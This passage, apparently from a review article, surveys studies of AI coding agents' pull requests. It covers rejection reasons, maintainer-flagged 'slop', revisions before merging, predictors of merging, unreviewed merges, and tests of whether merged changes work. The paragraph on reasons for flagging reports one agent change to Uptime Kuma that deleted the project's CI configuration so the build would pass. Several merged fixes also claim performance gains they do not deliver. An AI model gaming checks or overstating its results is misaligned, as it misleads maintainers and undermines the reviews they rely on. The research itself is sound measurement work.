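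Devin has so many workflow rejections largely because it closes its own idle pull requests. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and found that inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejections and 0.9% of Codex's. In one of their examples, Devin posted that it was closing the pull request after more than seven days without activity. A Codex pull request that nobody answers stays open, so a study of decided pull requests leaves it out but counts one that Devin closed for inactivity as a rejection.

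Alam and colleagues found the same contrast when they read 326 rejected bug fixes. They attributed 27 of Devin's 50 rejections to inactivity and 50 of Codex's 91 to failing tests. Their breakdown by agent has errors, since the reasons listed for Codex add up to 108 rather than 91, but the errors are too small to explain the difference between the two agents.

### Where the lists of reasons agree

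Two more studies sorted rejections into finer categories. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests across the five agents, but 38 were no longer on GitHub when they looked. Nobody had meaningfully reviewed 228 of the remaining 562. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed the project's builds or tests. Fewer contained a feature the maintainers didn't want (24), an incorrect implementation (19) or an incomplete one (15). In nine cases the agent failed to follow a reviewer's instructions, sometimes after several rounds of feedback, and four pull requests had legal problems, such as an unsigned contributor agreement.

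Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 rejected bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They left out Codex because they couldn't systematically identify what it had contributed. They found no clear reason for 151 of the fixes. The most common reasons for the rest were:

- inactivity (53)
- failure of the agent itself (23)
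- failed CI (21)
- replacement by another pull request (18)
- an incorrect fix (17)

The second of these covers cases where the agent crashed, became unreachable or produced no commits. In three more cases, the agent hit a limit on how many requests it could make. These are product failures, but they are weak evidence of how well the underlying model writes code.

The table below compares the four sets of categories. The percentages for Ehsani and colleagues are out of the 562 pull requests they could still read.

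| Share of rejections (%) | Ehsani and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues | Alam and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests read | 562 | 306 | 326 | 545 |
| Kind of change | all | bug fixes | bug fixes | all |
| No reason given, or no review | 40.6 | 49.3 | 8.6 | 69.0 |
| Another pull request did the work | 25.3 | 5.9 | 22.1 | 9.2 |
| Inactivity | in the "no review" row | 17.3 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
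| Failed builds or tests | 17.6 | 6.9 | 20.2 | – |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 6.0 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 1.1 |

Visible technical failures account for less than half of rejections in all of these studies. The relevant categories add up to about a quarter of rejections for Ehsani and colleagues and for Abujadallah and colleagues, and 39% for Alam and colleagues. Peralta and colleagues classed 35.7% as clear agent failures. The share is far lower for Nakashima and colleagues because they found few reasons of any kind. All of the lists also include duplicated work and inactivity, which depend little on the quality of the code.

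Studies differ widely on how many rejections have no explanation, even when they sample from almost the same set of bug fixes. The data that Alam and colleagues used contained 2,113 rejected fixes, and they found no reason or no review in 8.6% of their sample. Abujadallah and colleagues sampled from 1,497 of the same fixes, leaving out Codex's 616, and found no reason in 49.3%. The omission of Codex doesn't explain the difference, since few of its rejections in the first sample lacked a reason or a review.

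The difference probably comes from how the annotators worked. Alam and colleagues looked at the code and commit history, and followed links from each pull request to its issue to check whether another merged pull request had already resolved it. Abujadallah and colleagues relied mainly on the discussion and the CI results. Their annotators also agreed less often (a kappa of 0.605, compared with 0.82 for Alam and colleagues), and a third person had to settle 93 disagreements. How often annotators chose "no reason" therefore depends partly on how much they investigated. Investigating more uncovers more reasons, but it also involves more guessing about what the maintainer was thinking.

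Human pull requests also often end without feedback. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, 62.4% of them did, compared with 69.0% of agents'. Among agents, the share ranged from about half for Devin and Claude Code to more than 80% for Codex, Copilot and Cursor. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a similar pattern for security-related changes, where 38.8% of all rejections and 56.2% of Codex's lacked an explanation.

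Many of these cases have an innocent explanation. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that the person who started the agent is often the only one who examines its pull request. If that person dislikes the code and closes the pull request, they have nobody to explain the decision to. Nakashima and colleagues saw this so often that they suggest excluding pull requests closed by their own author within seven days when studying reasons for rejection. The developer may well have judged the code soundly, perhaps with better information than a stranger would have, but the closure doesn't show what was wrong.

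Reviewers' comments on merged and rejected pull requests differ slightly in subject. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compared 12,191 comments on merged pull requests with 2,558 on rejected ones. Security came up in 5.6% of the comments on rejected pull requests and 3.1% of those on merged ones, and testing was also a little more common in the rejected group. Comments about documentation and style were more common on merged pull requests, probably because reviewers rarely ask for polish on a change they don't plan to merge. Correct behaviour and features were the main concern in both groups.

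### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

The findings so far cover pull requests that agents had marked as their own. Maintainers also reject changes because they suspect that an AI wrote them, and "AI slop" is now a common name for low-quality generated contributions. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with labels such as "slop", "ai-spam" or "rejected ai". They also searched pull request titles for "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", since maintainers sometimes rename the pull requests they object to. They checked the 1,959 matches by hand and discarded 173 false ones, which left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

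Maintainers flagged very few such pull requests before autumn 2025. The monthly number then grew from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, and was still 335 in July, when the data end. Some of the growth may come from the word becoming more popular. The total is certainly too low, because the search misses projects that close such pull requests without calling them anything, or that delete them. Two Python projects supplied 42% of the cases: 454 came from Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, and 291 from Click, which helps programmers build command-line tools.

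Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 labeled pull requests, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues contrast this with a merge rate of about 85% in a study from before AI coding tools. The comparison isn't informative because maintainers apply the label to pull requests they have decided to turn away, which almost guarantees a merge rate near zero. The more interesting result is that half of the unmerged pull requests closed within about six and a half hours.

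Contributors disclosed the use of AI from the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. For the rest, the only evidence of AI involvement was the maintainer's judgement, and some contributors may simply have been inexperienced. But contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, including some in which they insisted that they hadn't used AI. If most of these pull requests came from agents, AIDev's method would count many of them as human.

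The researchers recorded every reason that maintainers posted, and a pull request could have more than one. The most common and some of the more revealing ones were:

| Reason from a maintainer | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| "Looks AI to me", with nothing further | 117 |
| Pointless change | 92 |
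| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account opening many pull requests | 82 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence that anyone had tested the change | 67 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |
| Build failed | 42 |

Bots gave a further 160 reasons, including 54 that amounted to saying the pull request looked AI-written. Maintainers closed or flagged 439 of the pull requests without giving a reason, which is only about a quarter of them, although the paper's abstract says most. Transformers and Click accounted for 339 of those 439. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers gave no reason in about a tenth of cases.

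Some of these reasons are good evidence about the code, such as a failed build or a fix that doesn't work, which anyone can check. One flagged change to Uptime Kuma, a monitoring tool, removed the project's CI configuration so that the build would pass, a small real-life example of satisfying the check instead of doing the job. But a maintainer can reject a change because of the author's profile, or because the project doesn't allow AI contributions, without reading the code. It is less clear whether "Looks AI to me" is evidence about the code. An experienced maintainer may have learned to recognize, from the style, a kind of contribution that usually turns out badly. Or the maintainer may be closing good changes along with bad ones, and there is no way to tell from the record how often that happens, because nobody tests the closed ones.

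### Repairs before the merge

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* has the earliest measurement of how often agents' pull requests are revised before they are merged. It covers Claude Code's first two months, from late February to the end of April 2025. Of the 475 merged pull requests in the sample, 261 (54.9%) consisted of a single commit. Watanabe and colleagues counted the other 214 (45.1%) as revised.

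The revisions typically took two further commits and changed nearly as many lines as the original submission (a median of 94%). Of the 214 revised pull requests, 47.7% received a bug fix, 29.0% a documentation update, 27.1% code restructuring and 23.4% a style correction. One revision made the program stop when it couldn't handle a file, where Claude's version had printed a warning and carried on. Another raised a version number that the agent had overlooked.

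Nearly half of the Claude Code pull requests in the study were revised, but that doesn't mean people had to fix the agent's work each time. The same developers' own pull requests were revised almost as often (41.5%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Revision is a normal part of getting code merged. The study also counts every commit after the first as a revision, so a developer who committed the agent's work in three steps before anyone reviewed it would count as having revised it.

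People didn't make all of the revisions themselves, since at least one later commit named Claude as a co-author in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests. In the other 126, or 27% of all merged pull requests, none of the revisions credited Claude, so people probably did the work themselves. Those developers were using a product that was a few weeks old, and the figures may be quite different today.

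Peralta and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting only merges where a reviewer visibly shaped the result. They found 56 among 364 merges (15.4%). In half of these, the agent made changes in response to the reviewer's feedback. In the other half, the reviewer added commits directly, usually to supply missing tests, fix CI settings or make the change follow the project's conventions. Another 20 merges (5.5%) had too little evidence to classify, and the other 288 (79.1%) showed no reviewer commits and no feedback that led to changes.

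The overall figure combines agents with very different rates. Reviewers had a visible part in 29 of Copilot's 49 merges and 25 of Devin's 107, but in only 2 of the 208 by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Copilot opens its pull requests before doing the work, so corrections appear in the pull request, whereas a Codex user can ask for several rounds of changes before the pull request exists. We therefore can't use these rates to judge which agent's code needed more repair.

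Commit records give a higher estimate of human involvement. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues classified the commits in 3,940 merged pull requests by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, using account names and the marks that agents leave in commit messages. They could attribute every commit to an agent in only 54.1% of the pull requests, and in 40.0% of those by Claude Code. On average, agents wrote 78.8% of the commits in a pull request.

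So up to 46% of these merges contained some human work. Peralta and colleagues read merges by the same four agents and found that reviewers had added commits to only about 14% of them. Both figures can be right, because many of the human commits probably came from the person who had started the agent, who isn't a reviewer in the usual sense. Some may have been trivial. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also count a commit as human whenever it lacks an agent's mark, so the share of merges with only agent commits is at least 54.1% and may be higher.

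Counting commits also misses repairs that people make by giving instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and human pull requests in the same repositories and found that 25.9% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were commands that steered an agent, compared with 1.6% on human ones. If a reviewer tells Copilot which function is wrong and what to write instead, the resulting commit is recorded as Copilot's, and Copilot appears to have finished the work alone. However, people don't seem to intervene more often when the author is an agent. Farrag cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones.

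When a pull request is repaired before it is merged, anyone using merges as labels has to choose which version of the code to label 1, for merged. The agent's first submission may contain a bug that a reviewer later caught, and the merged version may include code that the agent didn't write. With Codex, it is often impossible to tell the agent's code from the developer's. Codex's commits appear under the developer's name, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found an agent's mark on fewer than 2% of them, so they had to exclude Codex from their count of who wrote what.

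## What predicts whether a pull request is merged?

Before coding agents existed, contributors' standing in a project affected whether maintainers merged their work. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb studied 659,501 pull requests in 2014 and found that earlier interaction with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. In 2021, Wyrich and colleagues found that projects merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of people's. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe both results in *Merged, Not Measured* and look for a similar pattern among coding agents.

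A maintainer who favours a familiar contributor may be acting fairly, because the contributor's past work is some evidence about their next change. That evidence comes from outside the code, so the more a decision depends on it, the weaker the merge label is as a measure of the change itself.

### A repository's history with agents

Qi and colleagues studied only fixes for slow or wasteful code. They used version 4 of AIDev, which runs to 24 October 2025 and has 71,677 agent-authored pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars. They applied a text filter, then had language models sort the results, and then sorted them again themselves. This left 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. Of the 1,105 that projects had either merged or closed, 57% were merged.

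For each fix, the researchers measured the repository's history in two ways, using only decisions made before the fix was opened. The track record is the number of pull requests by the same agent that the repository had merged. The prior merge rate is the share of the repository's decided pull requests from all agents that were merged.

| History when the fix was opened | Fixes merged |
|---|---|
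| Track record: no earlier pull requests from this agent | 37% |
| Some earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |
| Prior merge rate: up to 40% | 33% |
| 40–91% | 57% |
| Above 91% | 84% |

Two of Copilot's fixes had descriptions of almost equal length (477 and 480 words), with the same number of headings and bullet points, and nobody commented on either. One went to a repository that had merged seven of its eight other decided agent pull requests, and the owner merged it after 18 minutes. The other went to a repository that had merged 2 of 14, neither of them from Copilot, and it was closed unmerged after a week. The fixes made different changes, so the repositories' histories may not fully explain the outcomes.

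The pattern doesn't show that agents earn maintainers' trust over time, because a team that likes working with an agent will merge many of its pull requests, and probably the next one, whether or not the earlier merges influenced anybody. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the prior merge rate may partly measure one developer's habit of merging their own agent's work.

### What remains after holding the agent and repository fixed

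Agents differ in where developers use them and in how they write, so Qi and colleagues also compared merged and rejected fixes by the same agent, and then those in the same repository. They combined many of these factors in a series of logistic regressions, each adding a group of variables to the previous one. These regressions have the same log-odds form as the model that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used to rank agents. Once the agent is included, the estimates for variables added later compare fixes by the same agent.

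The researchers measured each model's fit with a pseudo R², which is 0 if the model does no better than giving every fix the same chance of a merge, and 1 if it predicts every outcome with certainty:

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood with one chance for all)

The starting variables, such as the type of inefficiency, the size of the change, tests, outside review and the repository's stars, gave a fit of only 0.053. Adding the agent and its writing style raised the fit to 0.119, and adding the shape of the diff raised it to 0.144. The repository's history then raised the fit more than any other group of variables, from 0.145 to 0.232. With the other variables held fixed, each extra ten percentage points of prior merge rate multiplied the odds of a merge by 1.3, which would raise a fix's chance of being merged from 50% to about 57%.

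A project's popularity no longer predicted whether a pull request was merged once the model included the prior merge rate. The lower merge rates in projects with many stars therefore seem to reflect how those projects treat agents' pull requests in general, at least for performance fixes.

The within-repository comparison used the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. In each one, the merged and rejected fixes faced the same project rules and largely the same maintainers. One property of the code still differed, the share of changed lines that a fix deletes:

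deleted-line share = deleted lines / (added lines + deleted lines)

The share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. It was higher for merged fixes in 50 of the 74 repositories, higher for rejected fixes in 23, and tied in one. The difference also held for Copilot, Codex and Devin separately.

A high share of deleted lines usually means that the agent rewrote existing code instead of adding to it. One merged Codex fix replaced a repeated call with a shared one across 16 files, adding 32 lines and deleting 30. A rejected Codex fix of similar size added caching rules, a new file and a wrapper around existing code, with 48 lines added and 9 deleted. Maintainers may accept new caches and helper modules less often because they add code to maintain. Nobody has tested whether the same fix would be merged more often if it were written to delete more lines. In repositories that had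 merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, the deleted-line share didn't predict whether a pull request was merged.

### What a null result means here

Qi and colleagues detected no reliable difference between merged and rejected fixes in the type of inefficiency, the description, the tests or the attached measurements. Some differences did appear when they pooled all agents. For example, the median description was 271 words for rejected fixes and 97 for merged ones. But Codex writes descriptions of about 40 words and its fixes are merged often, while Copilot and Devin write hundreds of words and their fixes are merged less often. Within each of those three agents, description length made no detectable difference to whether a fix was merged.

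Projects merged 55% of the roughly 400 fixes that changed a test and 58% of the roughly 700 that didn't. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the merge rate for fixes that changed a test could be anywhere from nine points lower to three points higher. A large benefit from changing a test is therefore unlikely, but the data don't rule out a small one. The measure is also crude, because it records whether a test file changed but not whether the test was any good. Only 11% of all the fixes included a performance test or benchmark.

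Another experiment suggests that the code matters more than these categories show. The researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and asked a Claude Opus model which fix it would merge, without showing it the outcomes. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. Always picking the fix with the higher share of deleted lines would have been right in only 24. The model's main reasons were that the merged fix was easier to read, came with more modest claims and added less machinery.

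Caution about the 33 is warranted because some merged fixes may already have included improvements that a reviewer asked for, and the model may have seen these public pull requests in training. Still, the paper's conclusion that outcomes follow the repository's history and not the "coded content" of the fix depends heavily on the coding categories, which apparently missed a difference that a careful reader can see.

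### A gap that reverses without Codex

*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that pooling agents can even reverse the direction of an association. It covers all 71,677 pull requests in the same AIDev release. Projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests in which any commit had a "Co-Authored-By" line, which credits a second author, and 77.5% of the rest, a gap of −21.8 points (calculated from unrounded rates). When Codex is excluded, the gap is +23.7 points.

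The table shows how this happens. The counts for individual agents are approximate because each is the agent's total multiplied by a rounded percentage.

| Agent | With the line | Merged | Without the line | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 430 | 79.3% | 35,100 | 82.9% |
| Copilot | 21,100 | 55.1% | 2,400 | 13.2% |
| Devin | 5,910 | 56.2% | 270 | 29.4% |
| Cursor | 3,430 | 50.8% | 630 | 61.4% |
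| Claude Code | 1,520 | 65.6% | 420 | 64.8% |
| Jules | 20 | 62.5% | 470 | 58.0% |
| All six | 32,418 | 55.6% | 39,259 | 77.5% |
| All except Codex | 32,000 | about 55% | 4,200 | about 32% |

Codex almost never adds the line, so it wrote about 35,100 (89%) of the 39,259 pull requests without it. Projects merged about 29,100 of these, but only about 1,300 of the 4,200 from the other five agents. The combined merge rate of 77.5% therefore mostly reflects Codex's merge rate. The pull requests with the line come almost entirely from Copilot, Devin and Cursor, whose merge rates are all between 50% and 57%, so the pooled comparison is close to a comparison of Codex with those three agents.

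Removing Codex hardly changes the group with the line, but it leaves only about 4,200 pull requests in the group without it. More than half of these are Copilot's, and projects merged only 13.2% of Copilot's, so the group's merge rate falls to about 32%. A reversal caused by combining groups of different sizes and rates is called Simpson's paradox.

The positive gap is no more reliable than the negative one. Most of Copilot's pull requests without the line are drafts with a single commit, and many were probably attempts that made little progress. Within the same repositories, Copilot's pull requests with the line were merged 35.4 points more often. When Yu and colleagues kept only pull requests with several commits, the gap fell to −1.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Devin's gap shrank from 26.8 to 2.8 points when pull requests were compared within repositories. The line probably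 has little or no effect on whether a project merges a change.

In a simple regression that left out the agent and the repository, the co-author line was associated with a lower chance of merging, with a coefficient of −1.09. When the regression included the wider context, the coefficient was +1.44. A model trained on merge labels can learn the wrong sign too.

### How well context alone predicts a merge

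Yu and colleagues also measured how well a model can predict merges. Their metric, AUC, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen merged pull request higher than a randomly chosen unmerged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their main model used gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
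|---|---|
| Size of change, commits, co-author line, number of reviews | 0.774 |
| + which agent | 0.786 |
| + number of earlier pull requests in the repository | 0.815 |
| + names on commits, type of task, other workflow details | 0.832 |
| Only facts known at opening: agent, type of task, earlier pull requests | 0.741 |
| The same facts, in repositories not used for training | 0.710 |
| The same facts, for later pull requests | 0.641 |

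None of these models takes the code as input. A critic trained on merge labels could therefore be fairly accurate on pull requests similar to its training data even if it had learned mostly about agents and projects.

The most useful predictor of merging was whether the names on the commits looked like people's or bots'. Projects merged 80.6% of pull requests whose commit authors and committers both included a name that didn't match a known bot, compared with 41.3% of those with only bot names. Three-quarters of the first group came from Codex, which commits under the developer's name, so this variable partly reflects which agent wrote the pull request.

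The top four scores rely on information that may not exist until someone has reviewed or revised the pull request. A model using only facts known when the pull request is opened scores 0.741. This falls to 0.641 when the model trains on pull requests from before 15 August 2025 and predicts those opened in the following two months or so. Part of the fall may come from counting open pull requests as unmerged, since recent ones have had less time to be merged. But merge patterns also differ a lot between agents. A model given all the context but trained without Codex's pull requests scored 0.422 on them, which is worse than guessing.

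Scores can also be misleadingly high. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted regressions with 64 features to 33,596 agent-authored pull requests and 6,618 human ones. They then removed one family of features at a time to measure its share of the model's fit. Attributes of the submitter accounted for 69% of the fit for human pull requests and 76% for agent ones. Reviews and discussion came next, at 7% and 5%.

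This is probably weaker support for the 2014 finding about standing than it looks, because one feature in the family records whether the submitter also merged the pull request. When this was true, the odds of a merge were 219 times as high for people and 5,419 times as high for agents. It can never be true of an unmerged pull request, so the feature probably contains much of the answer that the model is supposed to predict.

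The scores for separate agents fit this explanation. The AUC was 0.997 for Codex, 0.969 for Cursor and 0.904 for Claude Code, which mostly work through developers' accounts. It was 0.775 for Copilot and 0.810 for Devin, whose bot accounts open pull requests that someone else merges. The same account opened and merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones. The regression is better evidence about who merges pull requests than about whether a merge could be predicted beforehand.

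### Approval and the author's merge button

In some projects, the ability to merge one's own work also explains much of the difference between agents' and people's merge rates. Qi and colleagues examined 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests opened in five repositories in the first half of 2025. Nearly all the agent pull requests came from Devin. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's, but among those that another person or account had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%.

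Agents' pull requests received outside approval less often than people's, at 35% compared with 53%. Among pull requests without outside approval, projects merged 12% of agents' and 61% of people's, and 88% of those human pull requests were merged by the person who wrote them. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, agents' merge rate was level with people's or slightly higher, at 39% to 35%.

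Two pull requests to crewAI, a project for building teams of agents, come close to a controlled experiment. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a model's prompt. The only recorded response was an AI-written review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got another contributor's approval within seven minutes, and merged the change seven minutes after that. The same deletion therefore has a merge label of 0 in one record and 1 in the other.

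When an agent works through a developer's account, that developer can merge its pull requests. Among the merged performance fixes, users merged their own agent's work 81% of the time for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. They did so within an hour for 209 of 306 such fixes, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from a person.

One pull request from Codex was supposed to store a sound display's frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. The project's owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes. But the new code checked a stored value that it never set, so the display still recomputed the data every time when working from decoded audio.

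### Merging without human review

More recent samples suggest that merges without a recorded human review are also common outside performance fixes. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged agent pull requests from May and early June 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. In 44.3% of them, no human reviewer took part, not counting the account that opened the pull request.

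The unreviewed share was higher in later samples of 268 pull requests each, at 54.5% in Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) and 56% in the latest edition of Amplifying's index. The table instead shows the percentage with a human reviewer. Its last column adds small personal repositories.

| Human-reviewed merges (%) | 7 May–5 June | 16 July–14 August | 30 July–28 August | All repositories, 16 July–14 August |
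|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 78.3 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 66.7 |
| Cursor | 87.5 | 70.7 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Devin | 41.7 | 32.0 | 51.6 | 13.3 |
| Codex | 38.7 | 32.0 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude Code | 33.3 | 44.4 | 30.5 | 31.7 |
| Jules | 37.5 | – | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| All sampled | 55.7 | 45.5 | 44.0 | – |

The samples for single agents are too small to show trends. Devin's rate, for example, rose by almost 20 points between two periods that overlap by about half. The differences between Copilot or Cursor and the rest are large enough to take seriously, although the definition of human review favours Copilot. If a developer assigns a task to Copilot and then reviews the result, that counts as a human review because a bot opened the pull request. A Codex user who reviews the code just as carefully is the pull request's author, so that review doesn't count. This can't fully explain the differences, since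 Cursor has a high rate even though it mostly uses developers' accounts, and Devin has a low rate even though it uses a bot account.

The overall rate probably understates how many merges go unreviewed. Amplifying's samples include up to 120 merged pull requests from each agent, regardless of how many the agent opens, but Claude Code opens far more than all the others combined and has one of the lower review rates. Busy repositories also have little weight in these samples. In Amplifying's much broader count for Devin, 86.9% of merged pull requests had no GitHub review record, even from a bot.

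In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues counted reviews on the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, including unmerged ones. They found no recorded review on 61.4%, reviews only by AI agents on 22.7%, and visible human participation on 15.9%. They point out that the absence of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody looked at the pull request.

Despite that last figure, people don't seem to neglect agents' work in particular. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Much of the difference in human attention therefore seems to come from the project, as with merge rates.

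*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development up to mid-2026. AI-assisted pull requests typically had a lower human review rate than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests people who open unusually many pull requests account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators".

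## Does a merge show that the change is correct?

A merge is moderately good evidence that a change works, and weaker evidence that it does everything in its description. Projects also reject some changes that work. To measure how often projects merge faulty changes or reject working ones, researchers need a second way to judge the same changes. They have asked maintainers to review patches that had already passed automated tests, re-run changes that projects had merged or rejected, and followed merged code to see whether anyone had to fix it.

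### Patches that pass tests but fail review

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an experiment with patches for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, and its automated grader counts an issue as solved if the patched code passes a set of tests. METR wanted to know how many of the patches that passed would also satisfy a maintainer.

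METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

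The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, on average across the five models. Some of that gap is noise, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a score of 100% means that maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human patches.

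Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 70% of issues and maintainers accept them on 34%. The unadjusted gap is 36 points. Adjusting the acceptance rate to 34 / 68 = 50% reduces the gap to 20 points. In METR's data, the same adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

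The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed and still didn't fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

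Reviewers add information that the tests lack, but much of it is about how easy the code will be to maintain. A long-winded patch that ignores a project's conventions may still work correctly, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure incorrect code.

### How noisy the decision is

Maintainers requested changes to about 15 of the 47 human patches, even though all 47 had originally been merged and so had a merge label of 1. Most of these disagreements were probably about details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The projects' standards may also have risen since the original merges. But a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a patch that needs a small correction from one that is useless.

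The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 55% to 81%. The adjusted rate of 50% in the example could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers would reject a good AI patch as often as a good human one.

Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader. These covered 27 issues, and maintainers accepted a patch for only one of them (3.7%). METR treats it as a valid patch that the grader wrongly failed. Even if the maintainer was mistaken, these reviewers very rarely accepted code that failed the tests, although they couldn't run the tests.

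Taken at face value, these figures make an acceptance much more informative than a request for changes. If we assume that the human patches work and the failed ones are broken, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch works by about 18 (0.68 / 0.037), while a request for changes divides them by about 3 (0.963 / 0.32). The first figure is very rough. With 27 issues, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 18%, which would reduce the multiplier to about 4. Patches that pass the tests but contain a subtler bug are probably also harder to catch.

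Ordinary merges are probably less reliable than the decisions of METR's maintainers. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, whereas developers often merge their own agent's work within minutes.

Other features of the experiment make it hard to say how current agents would do:

- The maintainers had no CI results, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests.
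- The agents couldn't revise a patch after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.
- Maintainers ignored missing tests, which made acceptance easier for the agents.
- The issues were old, so a maintainer might have recognized a human patch.
- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

METR also found that the gap between tests and maintainers widened by 9.6 points a year, but this evidence is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

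### Merged changes that don't deliver

Performance fixes are convenient for testing whether merged changes are correct, because other people can measure whether the code now runs faster or uses less memory, as described. Qi and colleagues checked this for 30 merged fixes in the study that also examined how a repository's history predicts merging.

They built the code from before and after each fix, then ran the same operation on both versions with small, medium and large workloads, 12 times each. A fix counted as successful if it made the code at least 5% faster or less resource-intensive on the large workload, by a statistically significant margin. If the fix's description gave a specific figure, the confidence interval for the measured improvement also had to reach that figure.

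By this standard, 18 fixes brought the improvement they claimed and 3 brought a smaller one. Six of the other 9 showed no significant gain of at least 5%, and the remaining 3 made the code slower. Only 10 of the 30 descriptions gave a figure for the improvement, and 4 of those fixes reached it. One fix, to the whatsapp-rust project, claimed a 1.25-fold improvement but made the program allocate about 10% more memory.

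Some results depended on the workload. A fix to the library java-util replaced a scan through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The new code was 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's own test, but 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower at one of the three workload sizes, so a single measurement could have been misleading.

The more worrying result came from extra tests that Qi and colleagues generated for the changed lines and ran on both versions. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. The difference was intended or harmless in 10 cases, but the other 14 fixes changed what the code did in ways that were not in the description. In 10 of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle.

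The java-util fix was one of them, because its binary search missed a key if the keys had been inserted in descending order. The project later repaired this. In another project, a limit on how often each client could send requests let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. A third fix changed a permission check so that a failed condition on one role could hide a permission inherited from its parent role.

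At most 16 of the 30 merged fixes both delivered the improvement and left the code's behaviour unchanged, and the number could be much lower. None of the tests that came with the fixes covered the problem inputs. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests were run on the old code, they passed without the fix. Only 2 fixes came with a test that failed on the old code because of its poor performance.

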